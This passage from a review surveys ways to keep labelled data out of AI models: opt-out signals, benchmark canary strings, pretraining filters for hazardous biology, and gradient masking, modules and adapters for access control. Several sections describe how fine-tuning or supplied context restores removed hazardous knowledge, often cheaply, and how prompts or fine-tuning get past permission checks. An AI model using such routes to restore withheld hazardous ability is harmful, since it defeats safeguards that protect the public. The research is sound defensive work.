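German courts have faced the same problem. A photographer sued LAION, a non-profit that had downloaded his picture in 2021 while building a dataset, although the picture agency's terms prohibited automated downloads. The terms were written in ordinary English. In 2024 a Hamburg court ruled for LAION under a separate exception for research, but suggested that a refusal in ordinary language might be machine-readable if software can understand it. An appeal court upheld the outcome in December 2025 and found that the wording hadn't been machine-readable with 2021 technology. On that reasoning, the same wording could become binding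 as software improves, so a standard format is safer for owners who want certainty.

The United States has no equivalent of Article 4. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had illegally circumvented a technical protection by ignoring robots.txt. The file is a request that crawlers stay out and doesn't control access, so there was nothing to circumvent. The ruling didn't affect the publisher's ordinary copyright claims, and an American court might still give weight to an ignored refusal under contract law or in judging fair use. For now, ignoring the file is legally riskier for a developer in Europe than in the United States.

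### Canary strings

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions for AI models. If the questions and answers are in the training data, a model may score well from memory, and the score no longer measures ability. BIG-bench, a large collection of such tests from 2022, therefore has a unique identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits in its files, with a request that developers drop every document containing it from their training data.

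A filter for a canary string searches for one exact string, so it needs no judgement about a document's subject and produces almost no accidental matches. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a forum post, explains that many later benchmarks included the BIG-bench string in their own. A developer who filtered on the BIG-bench string would therefore remove those benchmarks too, even without having heard of them.

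The same post reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 could all reproduce the string. Luck can't explain this, because there are 16³², or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible strings of that length. If web search is off, a model that produces the right string must have trained on text containing it, so at least one document with the string got past whatever filter the developer used.

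A model that recites the canary string could have learned it from forum posts, documentation or articles about AI evaluation that quote it, rather than from the test questions. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally entered the training data, and it left the benchmark out of its results. For the other models, reciting the string isn't enough to prove that they trained on the questions. Failure to recite it also doesn't prove that a developer filtered properly, because models don't memorise everything in their training data.

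Google chose not to filter on canary strings, as its employee Dave Orr confirmed, and searches for the text of the benchmarks instead. Defenders of this approach argue that it is stronger, because people often copy a test question into a discussion without copying the string. The author of *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* believes it is weaker. The two methods catch different documents:

| Document | Filter on the string | Filter on known test questions |
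|---|---|---|
| Original file of a well-known benchmark | Removed | Removed |
| Forum post that copies a question but not the string | Kept | Removed |
| Translation of a question, without the string | Kept | Probably kept |
| New benchmark, unknown to the developer, with the old string | Removed | Kept |
| Article that quotes the string but no questions | Removed | Kept |

Google's defenders seem to be right about how to keep famous benchmark questions out of training data, since those questions circulate widely without the string. The string is better for obscure or new tests. A developer can run both filters, and searching for the string takes so little compute that it is hard to see a good reason to leave it out. The main loss would be articles about evaluation, some of whose authors wanted them kept out of training anyway.

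### Copies, costs and checking

A robots.txt rule covers an address, so it has no effect on a copy of the same article somewhere else. Abu-Fadel reports that Paul Bannister of Raptive, which represents online publishers, called the new training token "window dressing" partly for this reason. The four companies have not promised to avoid buying text from other firms' scrapers or using Common Crawl, a non-profit's free archive of the web. In IPTC's survey, 41.3% of sites blocked Common Crawl's crawler, more than blocked any other, but a block added today does not remove pages from the archive's older snapshots. Keller and Thomson note that a robots.txt rule shows only what the server's operator prefers. A novelist whose chapter appears on somebody else's website cannot edit that site's robots.txt file.

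A developer that honours refusals also loses good text. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao found that reputable news sites restrict AI crawlers far more often than sites that spread misinformation. A compliant developer is left with a worse selection of news, while a competitor that ignores the file gets all of it. Refusing can also make an owner's site less visible. Google's new token will also keep a site out of Gemini answers that cite web pages, and Microsoft warns that refusing such use may make a publisher less visible in its AI products. Such losses are a poor explanation for the canary strings that got through, however, since a developer that drops a few benchmark files loses almost nothing and makes its test scores more believable.

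Outsiders have few ways to detect a developer who ignores an opt-out signal or canary string. A server log shows that GPTBot fetched a page, but not whether OpenAI trained on it or whether a developer bought the same page from a scraper. Canary strings are easier to check because anyone can ask a model to recite one. However, BIG-bench included its string for filtering, and the string has since spread across the web, so a model that recites it may not have trained on the benchmark. A publisher who wants evidence that a model trained on a particular document needs a marker that appears nowhere else.

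## Removing labelled data before training

Opt-outs and canary strings work only if developers drop the documents that carry them. Dropping documents is also the simplest way to enforce any other label on training data. A filter checks the label once, before training, and enforcement doesn't depend on the finished model following instructions, because the model has never processed the text.

Most research on such filters concerns hazardous text that developers label themselves. Commercial developers disclose little about their own filters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a recent language model, mentions filters for sexual content and unneeded personal data, with filters for particular harms to follow. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for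 gpt-oss, two models whose weights anyone can download. Stella Biderman, who worked on O'Brien and colleagues' study, told Fortune that the big companies have the resources to test such filters properly but are "incredibly secretive". The public evidence therefore comes mainly from researchers who compare pairs of small models, one trained on all the data and one on the filtered data.

### From keyword screen to removal

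O'Brien and colleagues designed their filter for text on biological weapons in two stages, the second of which takes more computation per document. Software first searches each document for the keywords on the list. Any document it doesn't flag goes straight into the training set, as 91.58% of the main corpus did. The rest go to the trained classifier. Documents that score below its threshold return to the training set, and the others stay out. Because the classifier processes only the flagged documents, it used less than 1% of the computation that training took.

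The developer then has to replace the removed text, or the filtered model would train on less text than the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on a little of the remaining text twice. In one version they also replaced hazardous documents with ones that had been flagged but then cleared by the classifier, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

They filtered the main corpus with the keyword list alone, removing every document it flagged. They used the classifier only on the 50 billion tokens for the last stage of training, which contained more specialist text. There, it reduced the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

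Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about harmless facts related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a separate test in which the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on the separate test, and they did not get measurably worse on unrelated subjects.

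Chen and colleagues got a smaller effect when they filtered out text about weapons with a small fine-tuned classifier. The model's score on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's margin over chance. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so there was little hazardous knowledge to remove.

### Hiding single tokens

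Rathi and Radford used two methods that act only on the tokens their classifier marked, which avoided dropping whole pages. Loss masking keeps the marked tokens as context but excludes them from the training loss, so the model isn't trained to predict them. Removal also excludes them from the loss, and replaces each one with a placeholder. For example, if the classifier marks "inserted the catheter" in "After lunch the nurse inserted the catheter and went home", the model reads the full sentence under masking but sees placeholders for those words under removal. Masking keeps the sentence coherent, though the model may still learn something about the marked words from reading them.

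Models small enough for a research budget can't do anything dangerous, so Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, then measured each model's loss, or average error in predicting the next token, on medical papers. They expressed the damage as the amount of computation a model trained on unfiltered text would need to reach the same medical loss. For the largest model with token removal, this was less than one seven-thousandth of the computation used to train it. For document filtering, it was about one thirtieth. The filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

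Rathi and Radford also found that when token and document filters raised loss on medical text equally, the token filter caused a smaller unintended rise in loss on biology text.

Removing a subject from a model's training data doesn't necessarily stop the model from learning to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered the others, but the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Their explanation is that a model can learn to refuse a removed subject just by telling familiar text from unfamiliar text. However, the filtered models were poor at telling one removed subject, neurology, from another, infectious disease. A developer with several labels to enforce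 could therefore teach such a model to refuse both subjects but would struggle to teach it a different rule for each.

When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A lower threshold can compensate if the model is large enough to learn the permitted subjects from the remaining data, but it makes the model perform somewhat worse on everything.

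### Why absent knowledge is harder to restore

Developers usually deal with hazardous knowledge after pretraining, by training the model to refuse. The knowledge stays in the weights, and anyone who has them can fine-tune the model further. Earlier research that O'Brien and colleagues cite found that a few hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer consistently undo such safeguards. One explanation is that fine-tuning mostly adds a thin wrapper over abilities that the model keeps, so an attacker only has to remove it. If the developer filtered out the hazardous text before training, the attacker has to find the missing material and teach it to the model.

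To test how durable filtering is, researchers act as an attacker would and fine-tune the filtered model on the kind of text that the filter removed. They test it at intervals and record how many steps, tokens or units of computation it takes to match an otherwise identical unfiltered model. A low score before the attack is poor evidence of durability. Rathi and Radford also tried RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal representation of a subject. It left the model much worse at medicine than filtering did, but most of the damage disappeared almost as soon as fine-tuning began. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up as the RMU model, while the model with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many.

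O'Brien and colleagues report a much larger advantage for document filtering. Their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous-biology papers, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, as an honest user might do, quickly disabled circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of hazardous text, but it didn't give the filtered models the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

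Ten thousand training steps are still cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attack costs about $50 in rented computing. O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing is no great obstacle, but argue that obtaining the text is. The question set and collection of papers they used had cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material should be harder to assemble. This argument fails if an attacker can get a ready-made collection, and filtering creates one, because the rejected documents are a sorted set of the most hazardous text in the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to release the documents their filter rejected.

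### Virus data in protein and DNA models

Developers have already filtered the training data of published biological models. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins, and those of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. Developers have sometimes cited such filtering to justify releasing a model's weights, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a summary by the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that took part in Maiwald and colleagues' study.

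Before that study, nobody had measured how durable these exclusions were. ESM3-open's developers had shown that the filter made the model much worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but hardly changed its performance on other proteins. Other researchers had improved some of Evo 2's hazardous abilities by fine-tuning it on viral genomes, but without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, they couldn't tell how much of the lost ability they had recovered.

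Maiwald and colleagues trained their own pairs of filtered and unfiltered models, using the design of an established protein model, ESM-2, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the model learns by guessing hidden amino acids in the chain. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect people. Filtered models with 35 million or more parameters were clearly worse than unfiltered ones at guessing amino acids in viral proteins, but about as good on other proteins.

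The gap grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved more. Maiwald and colleagues ranked mutations by predicted effect and compared the ranking with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 with or without the filter.

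This average combines very different results for different viruses. In the largest model, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the added error in predicting amino acids. The filter barely affected predictions of mutation effects for the virus family that includes influenza. A developer's report that it excluded viral data therefore does not show that the model performs worse on any particular dangerous virus.

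Fine-tuning on the excluded families restored almost all of the lost performance. This cost less than $80 even for the largest model, and most of the data is public, so O'Brien and colleagues' argument about scarce text doesn't apply. Maiwald and colleagues also fine-tuned the filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone. This restored 63% of the performance it had lost on viral mutations, but only 33% on a separate set of tests unrelated to the new training data.

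When the filter removed only some viral families, the model's performance fell mostly on those families, and the model did not readily compensate with what it had learned about others. This result favours narrow controls such as the Biosecurity Data Levels. If officials can keep new data on a few families out of circulation, filtering that data would give more protection than filtering sequences already on public servers.

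### Training against the removed text

A model still learns something about a filtered subject from the documents that remain. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also uses the removed documents to suppress that knowledge. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights to make the next token of a text more likely. After every 50 ordinary steps, DETER takes one step in the opposite direction on a medical document, making its actual next tokens less likely. Both methods select documents using the same classifier score, but with different thresholds. The filter removes the most medical documents, up to 20% of the corpus, while the suppression steps use only the most medical 5%.

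Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted the tokens it took to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did:

| Parameters | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter, then RMU | Document filter with DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
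| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest size, DETER needed 20.36 times as much fine-tuning text as the document filter alone. The side effects were modest. Loss on general web text rose by 0.01, and performance on biology questions fell slightly more than with the document filter and much less than with the token filter. Glarou and Jaggi used gentler suppression for the largest model than for the others, so the last two rows don't cleanly show how the effect grows with size.

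The multiple is impressive mainly because the baseline is so low. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, or perhaps a few hundred research papers. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack well past that point, the DETER model's results on medical questions ended up the same as the token-filtered model's. Nobody has yet combined DETER with token filtering, which seems the obvious next test.

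DETER can also make labelling errors more harmful. An ordinary filter that wrongly marks a biology paper only removes it from the training data, but DETER trains the model to perform badly on the paper if its score is high enough for the suppression set.

### What the model can still read or work out

Filtering training data limits what a model learns, but it doesn't stop the model from using information that someone later supplies in the context. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous-biology papers and gave models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well. Models with circuit breaking failed even when given the abstract, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

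This is a serious weakness for an agent that can search the web. If the developer needs another safeguard to control what the agent does with a fetched page, that safeguard might also cover what the model remembers, in which case the filter would add little. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the page doesn't need the model to find it. Their test was also easy, because they designed the questions so that a non-expert could answer them from the abstract. Applying a long technical paper takes background knowledge, and Rathi and Radford's filtered models almost always misused medical terms that appeared in a question. A more capable model might also learn enough of the background from the context.

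The weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could put the removed material in a database open only to vetted users, and serve everyone the same filtered model. It would then use the label that kept a document out of training to control who may have that document in context.

The model may also infer a missing fact from the remaining documents. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a language model only on distances between an unnamed city and named ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris without examples in the prompt or written-out reasoning. No single distance reveals the city, so a filter that judges documents one at a time would pass them all, just as it would pass harmless items that together reveal a secret. The experiment makes inference easy because every training example is a clue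 to the same fact. In a web corpus, clues to a removed fact would be sparser and mixed with errors, and it is unclear how often a model could combine them.

### Choosing what to remove

Filtering does the most unintended damage in subjects close to the target. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly harmed ordinary chemistry and biology. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, the document filter raised loss on biology questions by 0.44 and on general questions by 0.03. Better classifiers would reduce this damage, but perhaps only up to a point. Anthropic has cautioned that some hazardous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

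A deeper difficulty, which the National Academies raised about risky data, is that nobody can reliably say which documents give a model which ability. A classifier marks text that is about medicine, while the developer wants to remove text that makes a model better at medicine, and the two sets overlap only partly. O'Brien and colleagues ran into this when they trained filtered models on documents full of deliberately false biology. They expected this to reduce the models' knowledge further, but it often raised their test scores instead. They suspect that the false text still taught the models enough about the style of biology to guess better on the test.

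*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results so far and describes a rough pattern. Filtering out a whole field of science or engineering seems to give durable protection, but filtering out a niche scientific topic or a habit such as toxic language doesn't. O'Brien and colleagues think habits are harder to filter out because a model can be rude using words it learned anywhere, whereas a precise technical fact appears in few documents. Some models trained without toxic text were easier to provoke into harmful answers, possibly because a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to recognise it. Computer security is an unsettled case because attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge.

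If that pattern holds, filtering out data labelled with a narrow topic may be the least effective approach, even though it does the least harm to what the model learns about other subjects.

### From small models to large ones

Across the experiments, filtering reduced models' performance on the target subject much more than on unrelated ones. This held for web text and protein data, in models from tens of millions to 6.9 billion parameters. Where researchers compared model sizes, the damage grew with size. These results probably carry over to somewhat larger models.

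The durability figures carry over less well because they depend on what counts as recovery. O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted about 300 million tokens of further training, while Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered models caught up after 0.1 million. Glarou and Jaggi considered a model recovered once it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model trained on educational web pages. A model can probably do that largely by learning the vocabulary and style of such papers, but it has to learn the facts to answer O'Brien and colleagues' questions.

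Researchers also appear to disagree about whether larger models are harder to restore, but much of the disagreement may come from how much pretraining data they gave each model. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models recover on a smaller share of their pretraining data, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they need a larger share. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, whereas Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same 315 billion tokens. Judging from Maiwald and colleagues' computing figures, a model 20 times larger needed only about two to five times as much text to recover. If its training set had also been 20 times larger, that text would have been a smaller share of it.

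All of these models are much smaller and less capable than the leading ones. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs only until the unfiltered version got half the WMDP-Bio questions right. Shilov and colleagues feared that a much more capable model might need only the few documents a filter misses to learn what the filter was meant to remove. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the benefit of filtering could shrink again beyond some model size. Casper and colleagues cite one test on a far larger system, OpenAI's gpt-oss, in which researchers found the filtering ineffective. OpenAI has not published how much text it removed, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter was too narrow or the model too capable for filtering to work.

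## Confining labelled data to separate parts of a model

Filtering a subject out of the training data withholds it from everyone, including vaccine researchers with a good reason to ask about it. A developer could train a second, unfiltered model for them, but would then pay for pretraining twice. The developer could instead train one model on everything, using each document's label to choose which weights to update. The developer can later delete the weights trained on restricted documents, or load them only for users with permission.

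### Steering what each weight learns

During training, the computer calculates a gradient for every weight, which shows how a small change in that weight would change the model's error. Ordinary training then updates the weight:

*w* ← *w* − *ηg*

Here *w* is the weight, *g* its gradient and *η* a small step size. A label can act through a mask *m*, which is 1 if the weight may learn from the document and 0 if it may not:

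*w* ← *w* − *ηmg*

When *m* is 0, the weight still helps to predict the text, but the document leaves it unchanged.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced this family of methods in *Gradient Routing*. In one test, they added extra units to a small model and trained it on children's stories in such a way that stories about forests and trees mainly changed those units. Deleting the units afterwards made the model worse at forest stories, as intended, but also somewhat worse at other stories. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, the method reduced the model's ability on forest stories more than filtering the training data with the same labels did.

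Cloud and colleagues masked the signals that pass backwards between layers. A blocked signal never reaches earlier layers, so this also distorts the updates of weights that should learn. Shilov and colleagues calculated all the gradients normally and set the unwanted ones to zero just before the update, a method they call Selective Gradient Masking. In their comparison, a model fully trained with Cloud and colleagues' method was roughly level with a model trained on filtered data that was a fifth of the way through its training.

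### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues tested their method by training a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved for biology one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between words, and 64 of the 4,096 units that process each word. Articles that Wikipedia's topic classifier labelled as biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. Of the remaining articles, Shilov and colleagues treated a random 10% as safe and the rest as unlabelled.

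| Article | Weights used to predict it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled biology | All | Biology weights only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |
| Treated as safe | All except biology weights | All except biology weights |

The safe articles give the model practice at working without its biology weights. After training, Shilov and colleagues set those weights to zero.

They compared the result with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The first three rows below show how much less computation an ordinary model would have needed to predict each kind of text equally well. Higher figures are better for biology but worse for everything else.

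| | Selective Gradient Masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Related sciences | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | about 6% | −10% | −15% |
| Biology tokens needed to relearn | 92 million | 85 million | 92 million |

The filters' figures are negative because the filters improved general knowledge. Other articles replaced the removed ones. The 6% penalty for masking is relative to an ordinary model, so the gap between masking and filtering is more than 6%.

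Shilov and colleagues measured durability by fine-tuning each model until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered one. RMU, the method that scrambles a finished model's knowledge, lasted for only 13 million biology tokens. Masking lasted for 92 million, about two-thirds of the biology in the original training set, but the strict filter did equally well. The masked model relearned faster at first than weakly filtered models of equal general ability and finished at about the same time, so part of the removal was probably superficial. A developer with accurate labels would therefore gain little durability from masking, whose main advantage is that it copes better with missing labels.

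### Why unlabelled examples drift to the right place

Cloud and colleagues explain this tolerance by an effect they call absorption. Suppose the classifier misses an article on enzymes. The biology weights have already learned about enzymes from labelled articles, and they are active when the model predicts this one. This reduces the error, so the shared weights have less to learn. The update also falls mostly on the weights that already contribute to the prediction.

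In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues directed the learning for a single word, "California", to one position in the model's internal activity. Afterwards, words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" were also strongly connected to that position, although nobody had labelled them.

Shilov and colleagues measured absorption with stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the subject to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the part of the model reserved for labelled Spanish, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so about 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the shared weights. If they had instead filtered the labelled Spanish out of the training data, all of the unlabelled Spanish would have leaked. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million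 parameters, though even the largest is tiny.

The missing labels in this test were a random sample, so every kind of Spanish story also appeared with a label. Real classifiers miss particular kinds of text, such as translations or papers with unusual vocabulary, and absorption may fail if nothing similar has a label. Cloud and colleagues have some evidence that absorption can still work. They trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and labelled only 20 virology words, such as "genome" and "influenza". They then deleted the reserved units, repaired the model with ordinary web text and retrained it on two hazardous documents. Its loss on hazardous biology, not counting the labelled words, was still 0.171 higher than before the deletion, while its loss on web text was only 0.032 higher. The repair was essential, because the deletion had harmed the model's performance on web text even more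 than on biology.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) provides a more realistic test by using detectors that systematically miss some cases. It also uses larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters, but targets unwanted behaviour learned during fine-tuning rather than knowledge from pretraining.

### Several permissions from one training run

A developer could give vetted biologists the masked model with its biology weights intact, and give everyone else the version with those weights deleted. With the settings above, the biologists would get a poor model. So few weights were allowed to learn biology that an ordinary model would have matched it on the subject with 85% less computation. Looser masking reduced that figure to 30%, and deletion still removed most of the biology knowledge.

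*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method designed from the start to serve different readers. The model has a shared core and one small module for each restricted subject. During training, a virology paper activates the core and the virology module. It always updates the module and, in the main experiment, had a 50% chance of also updating the core. After training, the developer switches modules on or off for each reader. Four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, give 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations from one training run.

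When the labels were complete, switching a module off had about the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data. The modular model needed a fifth as much training as the five filtered models in the comparison combined. The similarity in effect held from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though Roland and colleagues trained each of the largest models only once. The gap in performance between permitted and removed subjects widened as model size increased.

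They also tried removing half of the labels at random. They scored each model by the share of an ordinary model's training that would give the same performance on the removed subjects, so lower is better. The modular model scored 0.60 and the filtered model 0.85. The improvement is large, but the modular model still predicted the "removed" subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. Some of that ability is general skill with language, which also helps with virology papers.

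Roland and colleagues attacked their models with only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning text. The later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant could also weaken the separation, but they haven't tested whether it does.

### One adapter for each permission

An organisation that starts from a finished public model can keep restricted data apart more simply. It freezes the public weights and trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on each restricted collection. The commonest kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one:

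*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, the adapter adds 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the size of *W*.

*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) gives each adapter the access label of its training data. In the paper's hospital example, a cardiologist and a finance officer both ask what an average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist's answer draws on an adapter trained on patient records. Software excludes that adapter for the finance officer, whose answer comes from adapters trained on payroll and supplies.

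They tested this with text from 21 websites, treating each site as an access category. The models completed documents and were scored on perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step. Four models scored between 1.9 and 4.2 with access to the right adapter, and between 15.2 and 68.0 without it. These figures mainly show that the adapters are useful. The security comes from the design, since an adapter that the software hasn't loaded can't affect the answer.

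The separation has a small gap because the program that chooses the most relevant adapter was trained on samples from every collection, including the restricted ones. Restricted text could therefore slightly influence which permitted adapter a reader gets, which is an implicit flow in Denning's sense.

FlexOlmo, a 2025 design from the Allen Institute for AI, uses much larger detachable parts, called experts. Each data owner trains an expert alongside a frozen public model without handing over the data, and whoever runs the combined model can leave any expert out. The owner does hand over the expert's weights, which may reveal some of the text used to train it.

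### When a reader has several permissions

Many readers have access to more than one collection. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to serve them. Running several adapters at once and averaging their effects ruined performance when there were more than two collections. Merging the adapters into one beforehand worked better, but performance still fell as the number of adapters grew. Training a new adapter on the combined data of each permitted combination worked best but took the most compute.

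Fleshman and colleagues had similar trouble. When they averaged the three most relevant adapters instead of using the best one, one model's perplexity rose from 1.9 to 43.0. In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) tried a more sophisticated way to average adapters and found no consistent benefit. However, their merged models answered only about 1% of the test questions correctly, so the test could hardly have revealed a benefit. Roland and colleagues' modules combined well, possibly because they had been trained together with a shared core.

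If every combination needs its own adapter, the numbers quickly get out of hand. With *n* compartments there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations, and each document belongs in the training data for 2ⁿ⁻¹ of them:

| Compartments | Possible combinations | Adapters trained on each document |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 512 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 524,288 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 550 billion |

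With three classification levels as well, ten compartments allow 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 different clearances. Jayaraman and colleagues expect far fewer combinations in practice. An agency can't have more combinations in use than it has employees, and many employees will share one. But each new combination still requires more training, so an employee who joins a second programme may have to wait for a model.

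Storage is a smaller problem. If each adapter is 0.1% the size of the base model, 1,023 of them take up about as much space as the base model.

### Blending two models

Separate adapters also learn less, because each one trains on only part of an organisation's documents. *DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) divides the access levels into two groups, trains a model on each, and combines the models' predictions so that a word is likely only if both models give it a high probability.

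Suppose the next word is "Falcon", the code name of a project that only the second group's documents mention. The first model has no information about the next word, so it gives each of the 10,000 words in the vocabulary a probability of 0.01%. The second gives "Falcon" 97% and divides the remaining 3% equally among the other words. A plain average would give "Falcon" 48.5%. DOMBA first divides each model's probabilities by that model's typical value (the geometric mean over all words), then takes the smaller result for each word and rescales these results to add up to 100%. "Falcon" ends up at about 0.01%, about the same as every other word.

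Segal and colleagues also prove a limit on what the combination can reveal. They define a word's exposure as the factor by which the combined model raises the word's probability, relative to other words, above what one of the two models gives it. Exposure over either model can't exceed the square root of the average factor by which the two models disagree, and no other way to combine them has a lower limit. When the models agree about most words, the limit is close to 1.

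Readers do need the secrets of their own access level. For each level, Segal and colleagues therefore take the model that hasn't seen that level's documents and fine-tune it on them, so that both models have learned them. In a test on recipes, where each type of dish was an access level, DOMBA had a perplexity of 16.9 (lower is better), compared with 27.9 for a separate model for each level and 15.6 for an unprotected model trained on everything. An attack to detect secret ingredients scored 0.81 against the unprotected model and 0.54 against DOMBA, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

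The method fails for a secret that appears in both groups, because both models assign the word a high probability. Compartments that share secrets must therefore go in the same group. If A shares secrets with B, and B shares secrets with C, all three must go together. Segal and colleagues think most organisations can still divide their compartments into groups that share no secrets. That seems doubtful for an intelligence agency, where a single source may contribute to reports in many compartments. They also didn't test the method for readers with several permissions, and running two models roughly doubles the computation needed for each answer.

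### Teaching one model to check permissions

A single model trained on all the data avoids these combinations, provided it can learn which users may see which information. In *sudoLLM*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues add a subtle, user-dependent signal to each query and train the model to give sensitive information only when the signal indicates permission. SudoLM, a separate project, uses a secret key that authorised users include in the prompt.

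*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that needs no further training. It finds directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to different permissions, and pushes the activity along the direction for the appropriate permission while the model writes. The paper argues that dividing up the weights is impractical, because restricted knowledge is almost impossible to separate from general ability without damaging the model. This is a fair objection to cutting knowledge out of a finished model, but it has less force against adapters, because they keep the restricted data out of the shared weights from the start.

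With all of these methods, every reader uses weights that contain everyone's secrets. A cleverly worded prompt may get past the check, and anyone who obtains the weights can remove the check by fine-tuning. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) warn in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* that fine-tuning on internal data can leak it to unauthorised users. Jayaraman and colleagues reject solutions that only make a leak less likely because, they argue, an organisation either has access control or doesn't.

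Some designs combine a permission signal with separate weights. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), a gating module sends requests with the right key to an adapter trained on private data, and all others to an adapter with defences against leaks. The design adds about 1% to the model's size and makes personal data much harder to extract. If the gate is a trained network, it can misroute requests, so an ordinary program that checks the key and loads the adapter would be safer.

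### Guarantees and tendencies

Denning's definition of information flow distinguishes these methods better than their test scores do. By that definition, information flows from a restricted document to an unauthorised reader if the document can affect anything that the answer the reader gets depends on.

| Method | Can restricted text affect an unauthorised reader's answer? | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
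| Adapters on a frozen public model | No, if the labels and the access check are right | Guarantee |
| DOMBA | Yes, within a proven limit | Limit, if the two groups share no secrets |
| Selective Gradient Masking | Yes, through unlabelled text | Tendency |
| Roland and colleagues' modules | Yes, because the core also learns from restricted text | Tendency |
| One model taught to check permissions | Yes, because everyone uses the same weights | Tendency |

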